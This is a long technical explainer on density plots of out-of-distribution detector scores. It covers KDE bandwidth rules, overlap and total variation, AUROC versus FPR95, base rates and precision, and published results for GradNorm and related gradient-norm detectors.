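For normally distributed data with standard deviation s, the best bandwidth is 1.06 s n^(−1/5). In the textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986), Bernard Silverman recommends a slightly smaller value:

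b = 0.9 × min(s, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5)

IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. For the five log norms, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.34. The curve falls from 0.65 near 1.3 to 0.46 near 1.8 and rises only to 0.48 at 2.0, so a reader could easily miss the second hump. For 10,000 test images, the rule gives a bandwidth of about a seventh of the standard deviation, so real gaps in the data are more likely to show in the curve.

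Silverman's rule still oversmooths data with several clusters, because the standard deviation then mostly reflects the distance between them. Take 1,000 norms, half of them close to 1 and half close to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half. The rule gives a bandwidth of 0.23, which makes each hump about two and a half times as wide as it should be. Such a bandwidth could blur features like the two humps that Park and colleagues found in the curvature of OOD datasets. Simon Sheather and Chris Jones (1991) proposed a method that estimates R from the data. It uses a preliminary KDE to estimate how sharply the density bends, then solves an equation for the bandwidth that fits that estimate. For data with two humps, this usually gives a narrower bandwidth than Silverman's rule.

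No rule for choosing the bandwidth is right for every dataset, so a simple check is to redraw the plot with half and with twice the bandwidth. A researcher can also use the bootstrap, which means resampling the images at random with replacement and recomputing the curve many times, to see how much a gap depends on the particular images. Chen describes confidence intervals based on the bootstrap and warns that they don't account for systematic error. For example, if too wide a bandwidth fills in a valley, it would do so in every repetition.

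### Artefacts

A norm can't be negative, but a Gaussian bump extends in both directions. With a bandwidth of 0.2, 31% of the bump for an input whose norm is 0.1 lies below zero. This makes the estimate just above zero too low, and Chen notes that the error at such an edge shrinks only in proportion to the bandwidth, not to its square. Cutting off the curve at zero removes the part below zero from the plot but doesn't restore the missing area. Under the predicted-class target, confident digits have norms close to zero, so this error lowers the ID curve where it should be highest. Boundary kernels reduce the problem, and log norms have no such boundary. The GradNormKL scores in pytorch-ood are negative norms, so their estimated density extends above zero instead.

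In a long-tailed distribution, a few images with very large gradient norms produce isolated bumps that look like small clusters, and they inflate the standard deviation. If 99 norms have a standard deviation of 1 and a hundredth lies 50 away from their average, the standard deviation of all 100 is about 5. A bandwidth rule based on the standard deviation would then choose a bandwidth about five times as wide and flatten the main hump. The interquartile range in Silverman's formula protects against this oversmoothing. Plotting log norms often helps too, as does using a wider bandwidth where data are sparse and a narrower one where they are dense.

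ID and OOD norms may also differ in spread. The variance of a Gaussian KDE is the variance of the data plus the square of the bandwidth, b². If the ID norms have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the OOD norms have one of 1, a shared bandwidth of 0.5 raises the standard deviation of the ID curve to 0.54 but that of the OOD curve only to 1.12. This smoothing flattens a narrow ID peak and makes the two curves overlap more than the data do. Separate bandwidths avoid this. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2020) went further and gave every feature channel of a network its own bandwidth, based on distances between neighbouring data points.

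Each density has an area of 1, however many images it comes from. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the SVHN set that Erdil and colleagues used as OOD data has 26,032. Where the two curves cross, a test with all these images would therefore contain 2.6 SVHN images for every CIFAR-10 image. Some plotting programs instead scale the curves by group size, which makes the smaller group's curve lower, and a reader may mistake this for a wide spread.

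The range of the axes can also mislead readers. Cropping the horizontal axis removes a tail, which may be where the groups overlap. Cropping the vertical axis cuts the top off a narrow peak and makes the two groups look closer in height. *WeiPer* (2024) plots feature values of ID and OOD images and sets the vertical range to make the differences between the groups visible. Its caption reports how high the densities would otherwise go, on average over the features, so readers can judge what is missing.

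### Why a KDE fails on the full gradient

The formula also works for points with several coordinates, so in principle it could take the gradient as it is, with no reduction to one number. But with d coordinates the random error grows to the order of 1/(n b^d), because a bump covers a smaller share of the space as d increases. Balancing this against the systematic error, which stays at the order of b⁴, gives a best bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)) and a squared error proportional to

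n^(−4/(4+d))

Chen prints the exponent as −2/(d+4), but Chen's error formula gives −4/(d+4). The exponent −2/(d+4) is correct for the error before squaring, and *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation* (2007) gives it for that error.

Reducing the squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many inputs for one coordinate and 10,000 times as many for 12. Erdil and colleagues mention a 1994 detector by Christopher Bishop that applied a KDE to 12-dimensional inputs, which was still feasible. For the 5,120 entries of the digit classifier's gradient, the factor is 10^1281. It is still 10^51 for the 200 dimensions that Wu and colleagues kept for CIFAR-10.

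The kernel's values also become too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent. At a point one bandwidth away from an input in each of 5,120 coordinates, a Gaussian bump has fallen to e^(−2560) of its peak height, or about 10^(−1112). A program that computes the kernel directly therefore returns zero almost everywhere.

High-dimensional data often have a simpler structure. The digit classifier's gradients, for example, lie on a surface with at most 512 dimensions, because h determines the whole gradient for a fixed target. Strictly speaking, they therefore have no density in the full space for a KDE to estimate. Even on that surface, a tenfold improvement would need 10^129 times as many inputs. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that the KDE's error rate is almost the same for any unknown density, and takes this as a sign that the method is a poor choice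 in high dimensions.

Erdil and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating a separate one-dimensional density for each feature channel. These densities are easy to estimate, but they don't capture how the channels vary together. Reducing a gradient to its norm also simplifies estimation, but discards even more information.

### Histograms and cumulative curves

A histogram counts the inputs in each bin. It puts no density below zero if a bin starts there, and a spike in the data still appears as a spike. But its shape depends on where the bins start as well as on their width. With bins of width 0.5 starting at 1.0, the five log norms give counts of 3, 0 and 2, which suggests a gap. If the bins start at 0.75, the counts are 2, 1 and 2, and the gap disappears. A KDE has no starting point to choose, but its bandwidth has much the same effect as the bin width.

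A cumulative curve shows, for each value on the axis, the share of inputs at or below it. It needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. For the five log norms, it climbs to 0.6 at 1.3, stays flat until 2.0 and then climbs to 1, so the gap is visible whatever the plotting settings. Switching to a logarithmic axis changes the curve's horizontal spacing but not its heights. The heights are also the useful quantity for a detector, because they give the share of each group on either side of a threshold. Peaks in the density are harder to see, because they appear only as steeper stretches of the curve. For a small sample, the cumulative curve is the safer plot, and a KDE drawn beside it makes the shape easier to see.

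It is often unclear which method produced a published plot. Huang and colleagues' plots of L1 norms for the uniform target and the predicted class are probably the closest published counterpart to a KDE of last-layer gradients. Huang and colleagues also plotted the feature term and the output term separately. They describe those plots as densities but don't state a kernel or bandwidth, so readers can't tell how much of a curve's shape comes from smoothing.

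The density plots in *WeiPer* are histograms smoothed over neighbouring bins, and the paper lists the smoothing width. Montazeran and Köthe call their plots of gradient norms histograms. *DBMF* (2026) explicitly uses a KDE with Gaussian kernels, but to plot the final scores of two detectors for medical images, not gradients. On one of the two datasets, the older detector's scores cluster near zero, and its ID and OOD curves overlap substantially. If those scores can't be negative, the Gaussian kernel distorts both curves most where they overlap.

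## What do two density curves show about separation?

The area under a density curve between two values is the share of that group's inputs that score in that range. A detector's error rates at any threshold are such areas, so readers can estimate them from two curves on the same chart.

Suppose the rescaled log gradient norms under the uniform target follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2 for digits (ID) and 0 for cat photographs (OOD). Larger norms then indicate in-distribution inputs, so the norm can serve directly as the score.

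### Reading the plot

The distance between the two means matters only relative to the spread. The curves share about a third of their area with a standard deviation of 1, but would share 80% with the same means and a standard deviation of 4.

The curves cross at 1, halfway between the means. Scores above 1 are more typical of digits and lower scores of photographs. At a score of 2, for example, the ID curve is 7.4 times as high as the OOD curve. Two normal curves with different spreads cross twice, because the wider one is higher in both tails.

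Many thresholds lie in a tail, where the plot is hardest to read. Accepting 95% of digits requires a threshold of 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, where the ID curve is only a quarter as high as at its peak and the area to the left looks negligible. But 36% of the photographs score above this threshold, so the FPR95 is 0.36.

| Threshold | Digits accepted | Photographs accepted | Error rate, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
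| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| 0.355 | 95.0% | 36.1% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 26.1% |

The two curves also determine the AUROC, which is the probability that a random digit scores higher than a random photograph. The digit's score minus the photograph's is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

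### The overlap coefficient

The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves:

OVL = ∫ min(f_ID(x), f_OOD(x)) dx

The overlap between two density curves, meaning the area that lies under both, is 1 for identical curves and 0 for curves that share no range. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes in psychology, gives the overlap of two normal curves with the same spread as 2Φ(−|d|/2), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations. When d = 2, the overlap is 0.32.

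The overlap has a simple relation to the total variation distance:

TV = ½ ∫ |f_ID(x) − f_OOD(x)| dx

*An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (2022) gives the overlap index (OVL) as 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of scores, between the share of one group that falls in the set and the share of the other group that does. Here TV is 0.68, because 84% of digits and 16% of photographs score above 1.

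If the two groups are the same size, the lowest error rate that any rule based on the score alone can achieve is half the overlap. The best rule assigns each score to the group whose curve is higher there, so it misclassifies the inputs under the lower curve. The area under the lower curve is the overlap, which is halved because each group makes up half of all inputs. For the digits and photographs, the lowest error rate is 0.16. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the same result as ½ − ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and extends it to groups of unequal size.

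Papers on detectors often report a "detection error", but they define it in two ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the minimum error with equal groups, which is 0.16 here. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the error at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which is 0.21 with equal groups.

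When the curves cross more than once, a single threshold may not give the lowest possible error rate. In *How do my distributions differ?*, Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026) compare a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 to a uniform distribution from 0 to 20. From 30 random values of each, they estimated an overlap of 0.46, and the exact value is 0.43. Suppose the normal distribution describes the scores of ID inputs and the uniform distribution those of OOD inputs. The AUROC is then 0.5, because both distributions are symmetric around 10. Yet if the two groups are the same size, a detector that accepts only scores between 6.7 and 13.3 has an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.36 for the best single threshold.

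Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the optimal OOD score is the likelihood ratio, which is an input's density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. On a one-dimensional plot, this corresponds to the ratio of the two curves' heights. A single threshold is optimal if this ratio only rises or only falls along the axis. But a researcher who accepts a middle band because of where one OOD curve lies has used that OOD dataset to design the detector.

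### Equal AUROC, different FPR95

Keep the means at 2 and 0, but give one group a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other one of 1.323. The squares of the two still add up to 2, so the AUROC doesn't change:

| ID standard deviation | OOD standard deviation | AUROC | Overlap | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.323 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 1.323 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

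The plots for the top and bottom rows are mirror images with the labels exchanged, so the curves overlap by the same amount in both. But the threshold depends on the lower tail of the ID curve. When that curve is narrow, the threshold can be 1.18, above most of the photographs. When it is wide, the threshold has to drop to −0.18, below most of them.

Published results also show such differences. With the uniform target, Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.3% on iNaturalist and 89.0% on SUN, so iNaturalist looks slightly easier. But at the same threshold, which depends only on the ImageNet scores, the FPR95 was higher on iNaturalist (50.0%) than on SUN (46.5%). If all the curves were normal with equal spreads, these AUROCs would imply an FPR95 of 42% for iNaturalist and 46% for SUN. The SUN result fits almost exactly, but more iNaturalist images pass the threshold than the AUROC would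 suggest, so the curves must differ in shape. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for systems that learn by trial and error, also found detectors with a useful AUROC for some kinds of anomaly but a poor false-alarm rate at their operating threshold.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated scores for nine detectors, divided into three groups with equal AUROC within each. One detector had an AUROC above 95%, but its error rates changed sharply with small changes in the threshold. Even among detectors with an AUROC of 100%, Humblot-Renaux et al. prefer one with a wide gap between the two density curves to one whose curves almost touch, because a wide gap leaves more room for error in choosing the threshold.

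They propose a measure that rewards such gaps, the area under the threshold curve, which averages the rates of false alarms and missed OOD inputs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that transforming the scores changes the result. Taking the logarithm of a gradient norm and rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 could therefore improve the result without changing which inputs a suitably adjusted threshold flags. A gap's width on the chart is informative only relative to how much the scores vary between samples.

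They also object to choosing a new threshold for each OOD dataset, which happens when researchers define FPR95 by the share of OOD inputs caught, as Zhang and colleagues do. A deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing it from ID data or from OOD data not used in the final test.

### Reversed signs, mixed subgroups and tails

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score has the wrong sign. If the digits in the example had the smaller norms, the AUROC would be 0.08. Negating a score changes its AUROC to one minus the old value, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* notes for a classifier based on gene activity, so the negated score would reach 0.92. The reversal is easy to see in the plot because the ID curve lies on the unexpected side.

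An average AUROC can hide a reversal. A score with an AUROC of 0.92 on one OOD dataset and 0.08 on another averages 0.5, the same as an uninformative score. The density plots for the two datasets would show the OOD curve on opposite sides of the ID curve. Flipping the score's sign on the second dataset would raise its AUROC to 0.92, but a deployed detector can't choose the sign this way because the type of OOD input isn't known in advance.

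The same cancellation can occur within a single dataset. In the three-class example, the unfamiliar input with a low-confidence prediction had a smaller norm than the familiar input, and the one with a high-confidence prediction had a larger norm. If half the OOD inputs score around 0 and half around 4, while the digits score around 2, the AUROC is 0.5, but the plot shows a hump of OOD inputs on each side of the digits.

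A small subgroup may not form a visible peak. Suppose the scores of 90% of the OOD inputs follow a normal curve with mean −1, and the other 10% have the same distribution as the digits' scores. The AUROC is 0.93, slightly higher than in the original example, and the FPR95 is 0.17, but the detector cannot distinguish a tenth of the OOD inputs from the digits. On the plot, these inputs appear as a low shoulder or a long tail under the ID curve. A researcher who sees one can check whether the images with those scores have something in common, or whether the OOD dataset accidentally contains familiar classes.

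### Why AUROC and FPR95 should come from the raw scores

A KDE widens both curves, which changes any error rate read from them. In the original example, smoothing with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.5 would give, on average, an overlap of 0.37 instead of 0.32, an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.92, and an FPR95 of 0.44 instead of 0.36.

A program can avoid these errors by computing AUROC and FPR95 directly from the scores, without estimating a density. For AUROC, it counts the pairs in which the ID input scores higher than the OOD input. A tie counts as half a pair, according to *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*. Gradient norms can tie, for example when very confident predictions make the norm under the predicted-class target round to zero.

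Ranks alone are enough. In the form that *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* uses, the AUROC is

0.5 + (average rank of ID scores − average rank of OOD scores)/n

where n is the total number of inputs and rank 1 is the lowest score. Take the earlier case of three digits that score 9, 8 and 4 and three photographs that score 6, 3 and 2. The digits have ranks 6, 5 and 3, with an average of 4.67, and the photographs have ranks 4, 2 and 1, with an average of 2.33. The formula gives 0.5 + 2.33/6 = 0.89, as counting pairs did. Changing the top score from 9 to 900 would leave the ranks and the AUROC the same, but would stretch a plot so much that all the other scores merged into one spike.

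FPR95 also depends only on the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of the scores first moves the threshold with them, so the share of OOD inputs above it stays the same, apart from tiny differences if the software interpolates between two scores.

The true overlap also stays the same on a log axis. Taking logs multiplies the heights of both curves by the same factor at each point, so they still cross at the same inputs. But a KDE's estimate of the overlap can change, because a fixed bandwidth on the log axis corresponds to a varying one on the original axis. Johno and Nakamoto (2021), in *Decision tree-based estimation of the overlap of two probability distributions*, avoid choosing a bandwidth by splitting the axis with a decision tree, though they assume the number of crossing points is known. With a single crossing, the overlap is one minus the largest vertical distance between the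 two cumulative curves.

### A significant difference can be too small to be useful

A two-sample test checks whether two groups come from different distributions. With enough inputs, even a tiny difference between the groups is statistically significant, so a significant result doesn't show that a detector can sort single inputs.

If the scores of 10,000 digits and 10,000 photographs both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by 0.1, the standard error of that difference is √(2/10,000) = 0.014. The difference is then about seven standard errors from zero (z = 7.1). With equal means, a difference this large would occur about once or twice in a trillion such tests. Yet the two density curves would almost coincide, with an overlap of 0.96, an AUROC of 0.53 and an FPR95 of 0.94.

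Two groups of 25 inputs whose means are two standard deviations apart would also give a z of 7.1, with an AUROC of 0.92. Readers therefore can't use the significance level to tell a useful score from a useless one unless they also know the number of inputs and calculate the size of the difference.

The two questions are closely related, though. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied normal groups with a shared covariance. A linear classifier can then do better than chance only if the means differ, so its accuracy on held-out data can serve as a test statistic. They showed that such a test is as powerful as the best possible one, up to a constant factor. But the test only checks whether accuracy exceeds 50%. In the example with a shift of 0.1, the best threshold is right 52% of the time. On 10,000 held-out inputs, half from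 each group, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so 52% would be four standard errors above chance.

Geneticists have had the same problem with gene variants that had a statistically significant link to complex diseases but did little to predict who would become ill. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) attributes this to a difference between the properties that make a variable significant and those that make it predictive. It also shows that strong predictors don't always appear highly significant. The distributions of Calignano and colleagues are a simple example, since a test of the means would show no significant difference, but an acceptance band sorts the inputs fairly well.

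### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

An overlap estimated from samples is almost always below 1, even if both groups come from the same distribution, because the two samples differ by chance. A permutation test shows how low it could fall by chance alone. Calignano and colleagues use the area that the curves don't share, 1 − OVL, as their test statistic. Applied to gradient norms, the procedure would be:

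1. Compute 1 − OVL for the real ID and OOD groups.
2. Pool all the scores and assign them to two groups of the original sizes at random.
3. Estimate both densities again and recompute 1 − OVL.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.
5. Compute p = (count + 1)/(B + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. It also means p can't be zero. With 999 permutations, the lowest possible p is 0.001.

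Calignano and colleagues applied the test to the times that 29 people took to read common and rare words. The overlap was 0.64, and 23 of 3,000 permutations gave a difference as large as the observed one, so p = 24/3,001, or 0.008. A t-test on the means gave p = 0.16. In their simulations, the overlap test had good power with about 50 or more observations per group. But they didn't simulate outliers, and long-tailed gradient norms can contain many.

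The shuffling has to match how the data were collected. Each person in the reading experiment read both kinds of words, so Calignano and colleagues exchanged labels only within each person's data. A comparison of clear and blurred versions of the same traffic signs also needs to exchange labels only between versions of the same sign.

A small p-value shows only that the groups differ. A bootstrap interval for the AUROC is more useful for estimating how well a score separates them. A program resamples the ID and OOD scores separately, recomputes the AUROC perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the two groups of 10,000 inputs with a shift of 0.1, the interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.54. The difference is real because the interval excludes 0.5, but every value in it is too low for a good detector. For the two groups of 25 inputs with a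 shift of 2, the standard error is about 0.04, so the AUROC could easily be 0.85 or 0.98.

FPR95 is less certain than AUROC because its threshold depends on a few ID inputs in the tail. With 100 ID inputs, only five lie below the threshold. Even with 10,000 inputs per group in the original example, the 95% interval for FPR95 is about 0.34 to 0.38, roughly five times as wide as AUROC's. Each bootstrap repetition should therefore recompute the threshold.

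Bootstrapping the overlap works in the same way, but it can't replace the permutation test. If the two groups have the same distribution, the true overlap is 1, but nearly all the bootstrap estimates will be below 1 and the interval will usually exclude it. The bootstrap also treats inputs as independent, so if the images are video frames, the program should resample whole videos. The interval covers only chance variation in which images were sampled, so it gives no information about a different OOD dataset.

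### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The two curves show how likely a score is for a digit and for a photograph. Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely an input with that score is to be a photograph. *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* makes the same distinction for brain scans, where most studies compare groups of patients and healthy people but a doctor has to diagnose one person. Calculating the second probability from the first requires the base rate, which is the share of OOD inputs among all inputs. The plot doesn't show the base rate because each curve is scaled to an area of 1.

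Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD. The threshold of 0.355 from the original example flags about 64 of the 100 OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only 11% of the roughly 559 flagged inputs are OOD. In a balanced test with 10,000 inputs per group, the same detector would flag about 6,390 OOD inputs and 500 familiar ones, so 93% of the flagged inputs would be OOD. The curves, the AUROC and the FPR95 are the same in both cases.

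In general, the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

precision = πT/(πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the base rate, T is the share of OOD inputs flagged and F is the share of ID inputs flagged. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) uses this formula for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be right, compared with 13% for an ensemble of detectors whose false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

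An input that scores 0.355, the threshold, has only a 3.5% probability of being a photograph. The OOD curve is 3.6 times as high as the ID curve at that score, but there are 99 digits for every photograph.

Lowering the threshold improves precision, but the detector misses more OOD inputs. At −0.9, half of the alarms are correct, but the detector catches only 18 of the 100 OOD inputs. It makes the fewest errors, 95, at −1.3, where it catches ten OOD inputs and raises five false alarms. That is only five fewer errors than a detector that accepts everything would make.

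Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for computer security, assuming a million log records per day, 20 of them from attacks. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected the staff to ignore them.

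OOD test sets rarely have a realistic base rate. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests for medical images, notes that OOD inputs are rare in clinical use and that having many of them in a test set raises the measured precision. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended reporting the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC because AUROC ignores the base rate, but this area depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test set, not the share in deployment. If the real base rate is unknown, a researcher can calculate the precision for several plausible values. At the threshold of 0.355, precision is 1.3% if one input in 1,000 is OOD and 59% if one in ten is.

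## How well do last-layer gradient norms separate inputs, and is the gradient needed?

The best-known test of last-layer gradient norms is GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues published in 2021. It scores an image by the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient, computed with a uniform target, and a larger norm indicates that the image is more likely to be in-distribution. A year later, Igoe and colleagues argued that the score works only because it combines the size of the features with the confidence of the output, and that neither requires a gradient to compute.

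### GradNorm on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues used a ResNetv2-101, an image network that Google had trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their OOD images were 10,000 photos of plants and animals from iNaturalist, 10,000 scenes each from SUN and Places, and the 5,640 images in the Textures collection. None of the OOD classes occur in ImageNet.

The GradNorm paper compares GradNorm with four other scores, including energy, ODIN and Mahalanobis. The energy score is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)), the negative of the energy loss. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, the ODIN score is the top softmax probability after dividing all the logits by 1,000. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the data.

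| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 62.02% | 81.69% |
| Top softmax probability | 79.29% | 76.96% |
| ODIN | 82.56% | 72.99% |
| Energy | 82.74% | 71.03% |
| GradNorm | 86.31% | 54.70% |

GradNorm beat the energy score by 3.6 points of AUROC but by 16.3 points of FPR95. If all the score distributions were normal with equal spreads, these AUROCs would imply an FPR95 of about 54% for GradNorm and 62% for energy. The energy score's actual FPR95 was much higher than 62%, so much of GradNorm's advantage is near the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images.

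The same happened with a second network, DenseNet-121, where GradNorm's AUROC was only 0.8 points higher than the energy score's (88.07% against 87.30%) but its FPR95 was 10.3 points lower. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the AUROCs were 93.12% for GradNorm and 92.59% for the energy score. By AUROC alone, the two scores seem about equally good on these networks.

GradNorm's results also vary widely between OOD sets, which the averages don't show. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 1.1% on crops from LSUN and 88.7% on Places365, although both sets contain photographs of scenes. On Places365, the top softmax probability had a higher AUROC than GradNorm for both this network and the one trained on CIFAR-10.

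### Layers, norms and model size

Huang and colleagues then varied one part of the score at a time. Gradients from the four blocks of layers before the last layer gave average AUROCs of 76.41%, 76.63%, 78.11% and 85.11%, in order from first to fourth. The last layer alone gave 86.31%, but all layers together gave 81.14%. An L1 norm over the whole network sums the gradient entries from every layer, so layers with a weak signal dilute the signal from the better ones.

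The choice of norm mattered even more. The average AUROC fell to 79.00% with the L2 norm and to 74.27% with the L∞ norm. The norm affects both the feature term and the output term. Exponents below 1 give small entries more weight than L1 does. An exponent of 0.8 lowered the average to 84.84%, although the effect varied by dataset: AUROC rose from 81.07% to 92.07% on Textures but fell from 90.33% to 82.69% on iNaturalist. L1 is the best compromise for these four sets when the kind of OOD image isn't known in advance.

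Temperature shows a similar pattern. Raising it from 1 to 2 left the average almost unchanged, at 86.13%, but gained about 2.7 points on each of the scene datasets and lost about 3 on each of the other two. At very high temperatures the AUROC dropped to about 77%. The ranking of inputs changes at these temperatures because the output term becomes proportional to how widely the logits spread around their mean, which appears to be a poorer signal than the distance of p from uniform. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the output term going to zero as softmax becomes flatter, but shrinking every score by the same factor can't change an AUROC.

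Larger networks did worse. The AUROC was 84.63% for a network labelled 101x1 and 78.89% for 101x3, which is equally deep but three times as wide. It was also 2.3 points lower for 50x3 than for 50x1. Huang and colleagues suggest that surplus capacity makes the gradients of ID and OOD images more alike. They give no figures for other scores on the larger networks, so the problem may not be specific to gradients. The main experiment also used a ResNetv2-101 and reached 86.31%, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

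### What the two factors contribute

Huang and colleagues plotted the densities of the feature term and the output term, and each overlapped more between ImageNet and OOD images than the product did. They also used each term as a score:

| OOD set | Feature term | Output term | Product (GradNorm) | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 74.3% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| SUN | 78.7% | 83.1% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
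| Places | 72.8% | 79.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Textures | 72.8% | 76.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Average | 74.65% | 81.66% | 86.31% | |

The last column gives the AUROC calculated for the best weighted sum of two scores, assuming that they are independent and normal within each group of images and that each has the same spread in both groups. If the scores' separate AUROCs are Φ(a) and Φ(b), the best weighted sum has an AUROC of Φ(√(a² + b²)). The log of GradNorm is an equally weighted sum of the logs of its two terms. The measured AUROCs are within 1.4 points of the calculated ones, so multiplying the terms combines them about as well as could be expected for two independent signals of this strength, with no weight to tune.

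*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* still explains GradNorm by these two factors. The benchmarks under "Why can a clear separation come from an unreliable detector?" compare the method with newer detectors.

### The case against gradients

Igoe and colleagues accept the factorisation but conclude that the gradient is only one way to compute the product of a feature size and a measure of confidence, and that other combinations may work better. They tested this with publicly available networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each dataset served as ID against each of the other two as OOD, giving six pairs with 10,000 test images on each side.

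They compared GradNorm with ExGrad, their own gradient score, which averages the norms for the different labels using the model's probabilities as weights. They also tested the output term of each score without the feature term. These are the AUROCs for the last layer:

| ID | OOD | GradNorm | GradNorm's output term | ExGrad | ExGrad's output term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.972 |
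| MNIST | SVHN | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.995 | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.926 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.956 |
| Average | | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.933 |

The output terms had the two highest averages of all the scores in the test, and each did better than the corresponding gradient score on five of the six pairs. Including the feature size therefore usually made detection worse for these networks.

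The exceptions are consistent with the algebra. GradNorm's output term is large for confident predictions and ExGrad's is small, so a feature size that helps one score should hurt the other. For the CIFAR-10 network and SVHN images, multiplying by the feature size raised GradNorm from 0.948 to 0.995 and lowered ExGrad from 0.944 to 0.919, which is consistent with CIFAR-10 images having larger features than SVHN images. For the SVHN network and MNIST images, it lowered GradNorm and raised ExGrad, which suggests that the MNIST images had larger features than the SVHN images.

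Two of the six pairs, including the one with GradNorm's worst result (0.735), combine SVHN and MNIST, which both show the digits 0 to 9. An MNIST 7 looks different from a house number, but it belongs to a class the SVHN network was trained on, so it counts as ID under the convention that covariate-shifted inputs are ID. A network that classifies the 7 correctly and gives it an ordinary gradient has arguably done well. Without these two pairs, GradNorm averages 0.93 and its output term 0.95, which narrows the output term's lead from 2.9 points to 1.9.

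### Feature size times energy

On ImageNet, Igoe and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same four OOD sets as Huang and colleagues but got different results. They tested four output scores, both alone and multiplied by the L1 norm of h. One score, VarSum, is 1 minus ExGrad's output term, so higher values indicate a familiar image.

| Output score | Alone | Times feature size |
|---|---|---|
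| Top softmax probability | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| VarSum | 0.799 | 0.748 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |

Here the feature size helped three of the four. Igoe and colleagues suggest that large networks are overconfident, so their probabilities alone are a weaker signal than those of a small digit classifier. Multiplying the energy score by the feature size beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

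The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can't be computed from p alone. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 but leaves p unchanged. The product with energy keeps this level, which GradNorm discards. Since the logits are computed from h with fixed weights, h already contains the extra information.

However, the gain is small and comes from one network. Igoe and colleagues also tried 48 combinations of output score and feature norm. The best, energy times a norm of h with exponent 0.3, reached 0.917. They point out that they chose it using the test images, so the comparison isn't fair to the other methods.

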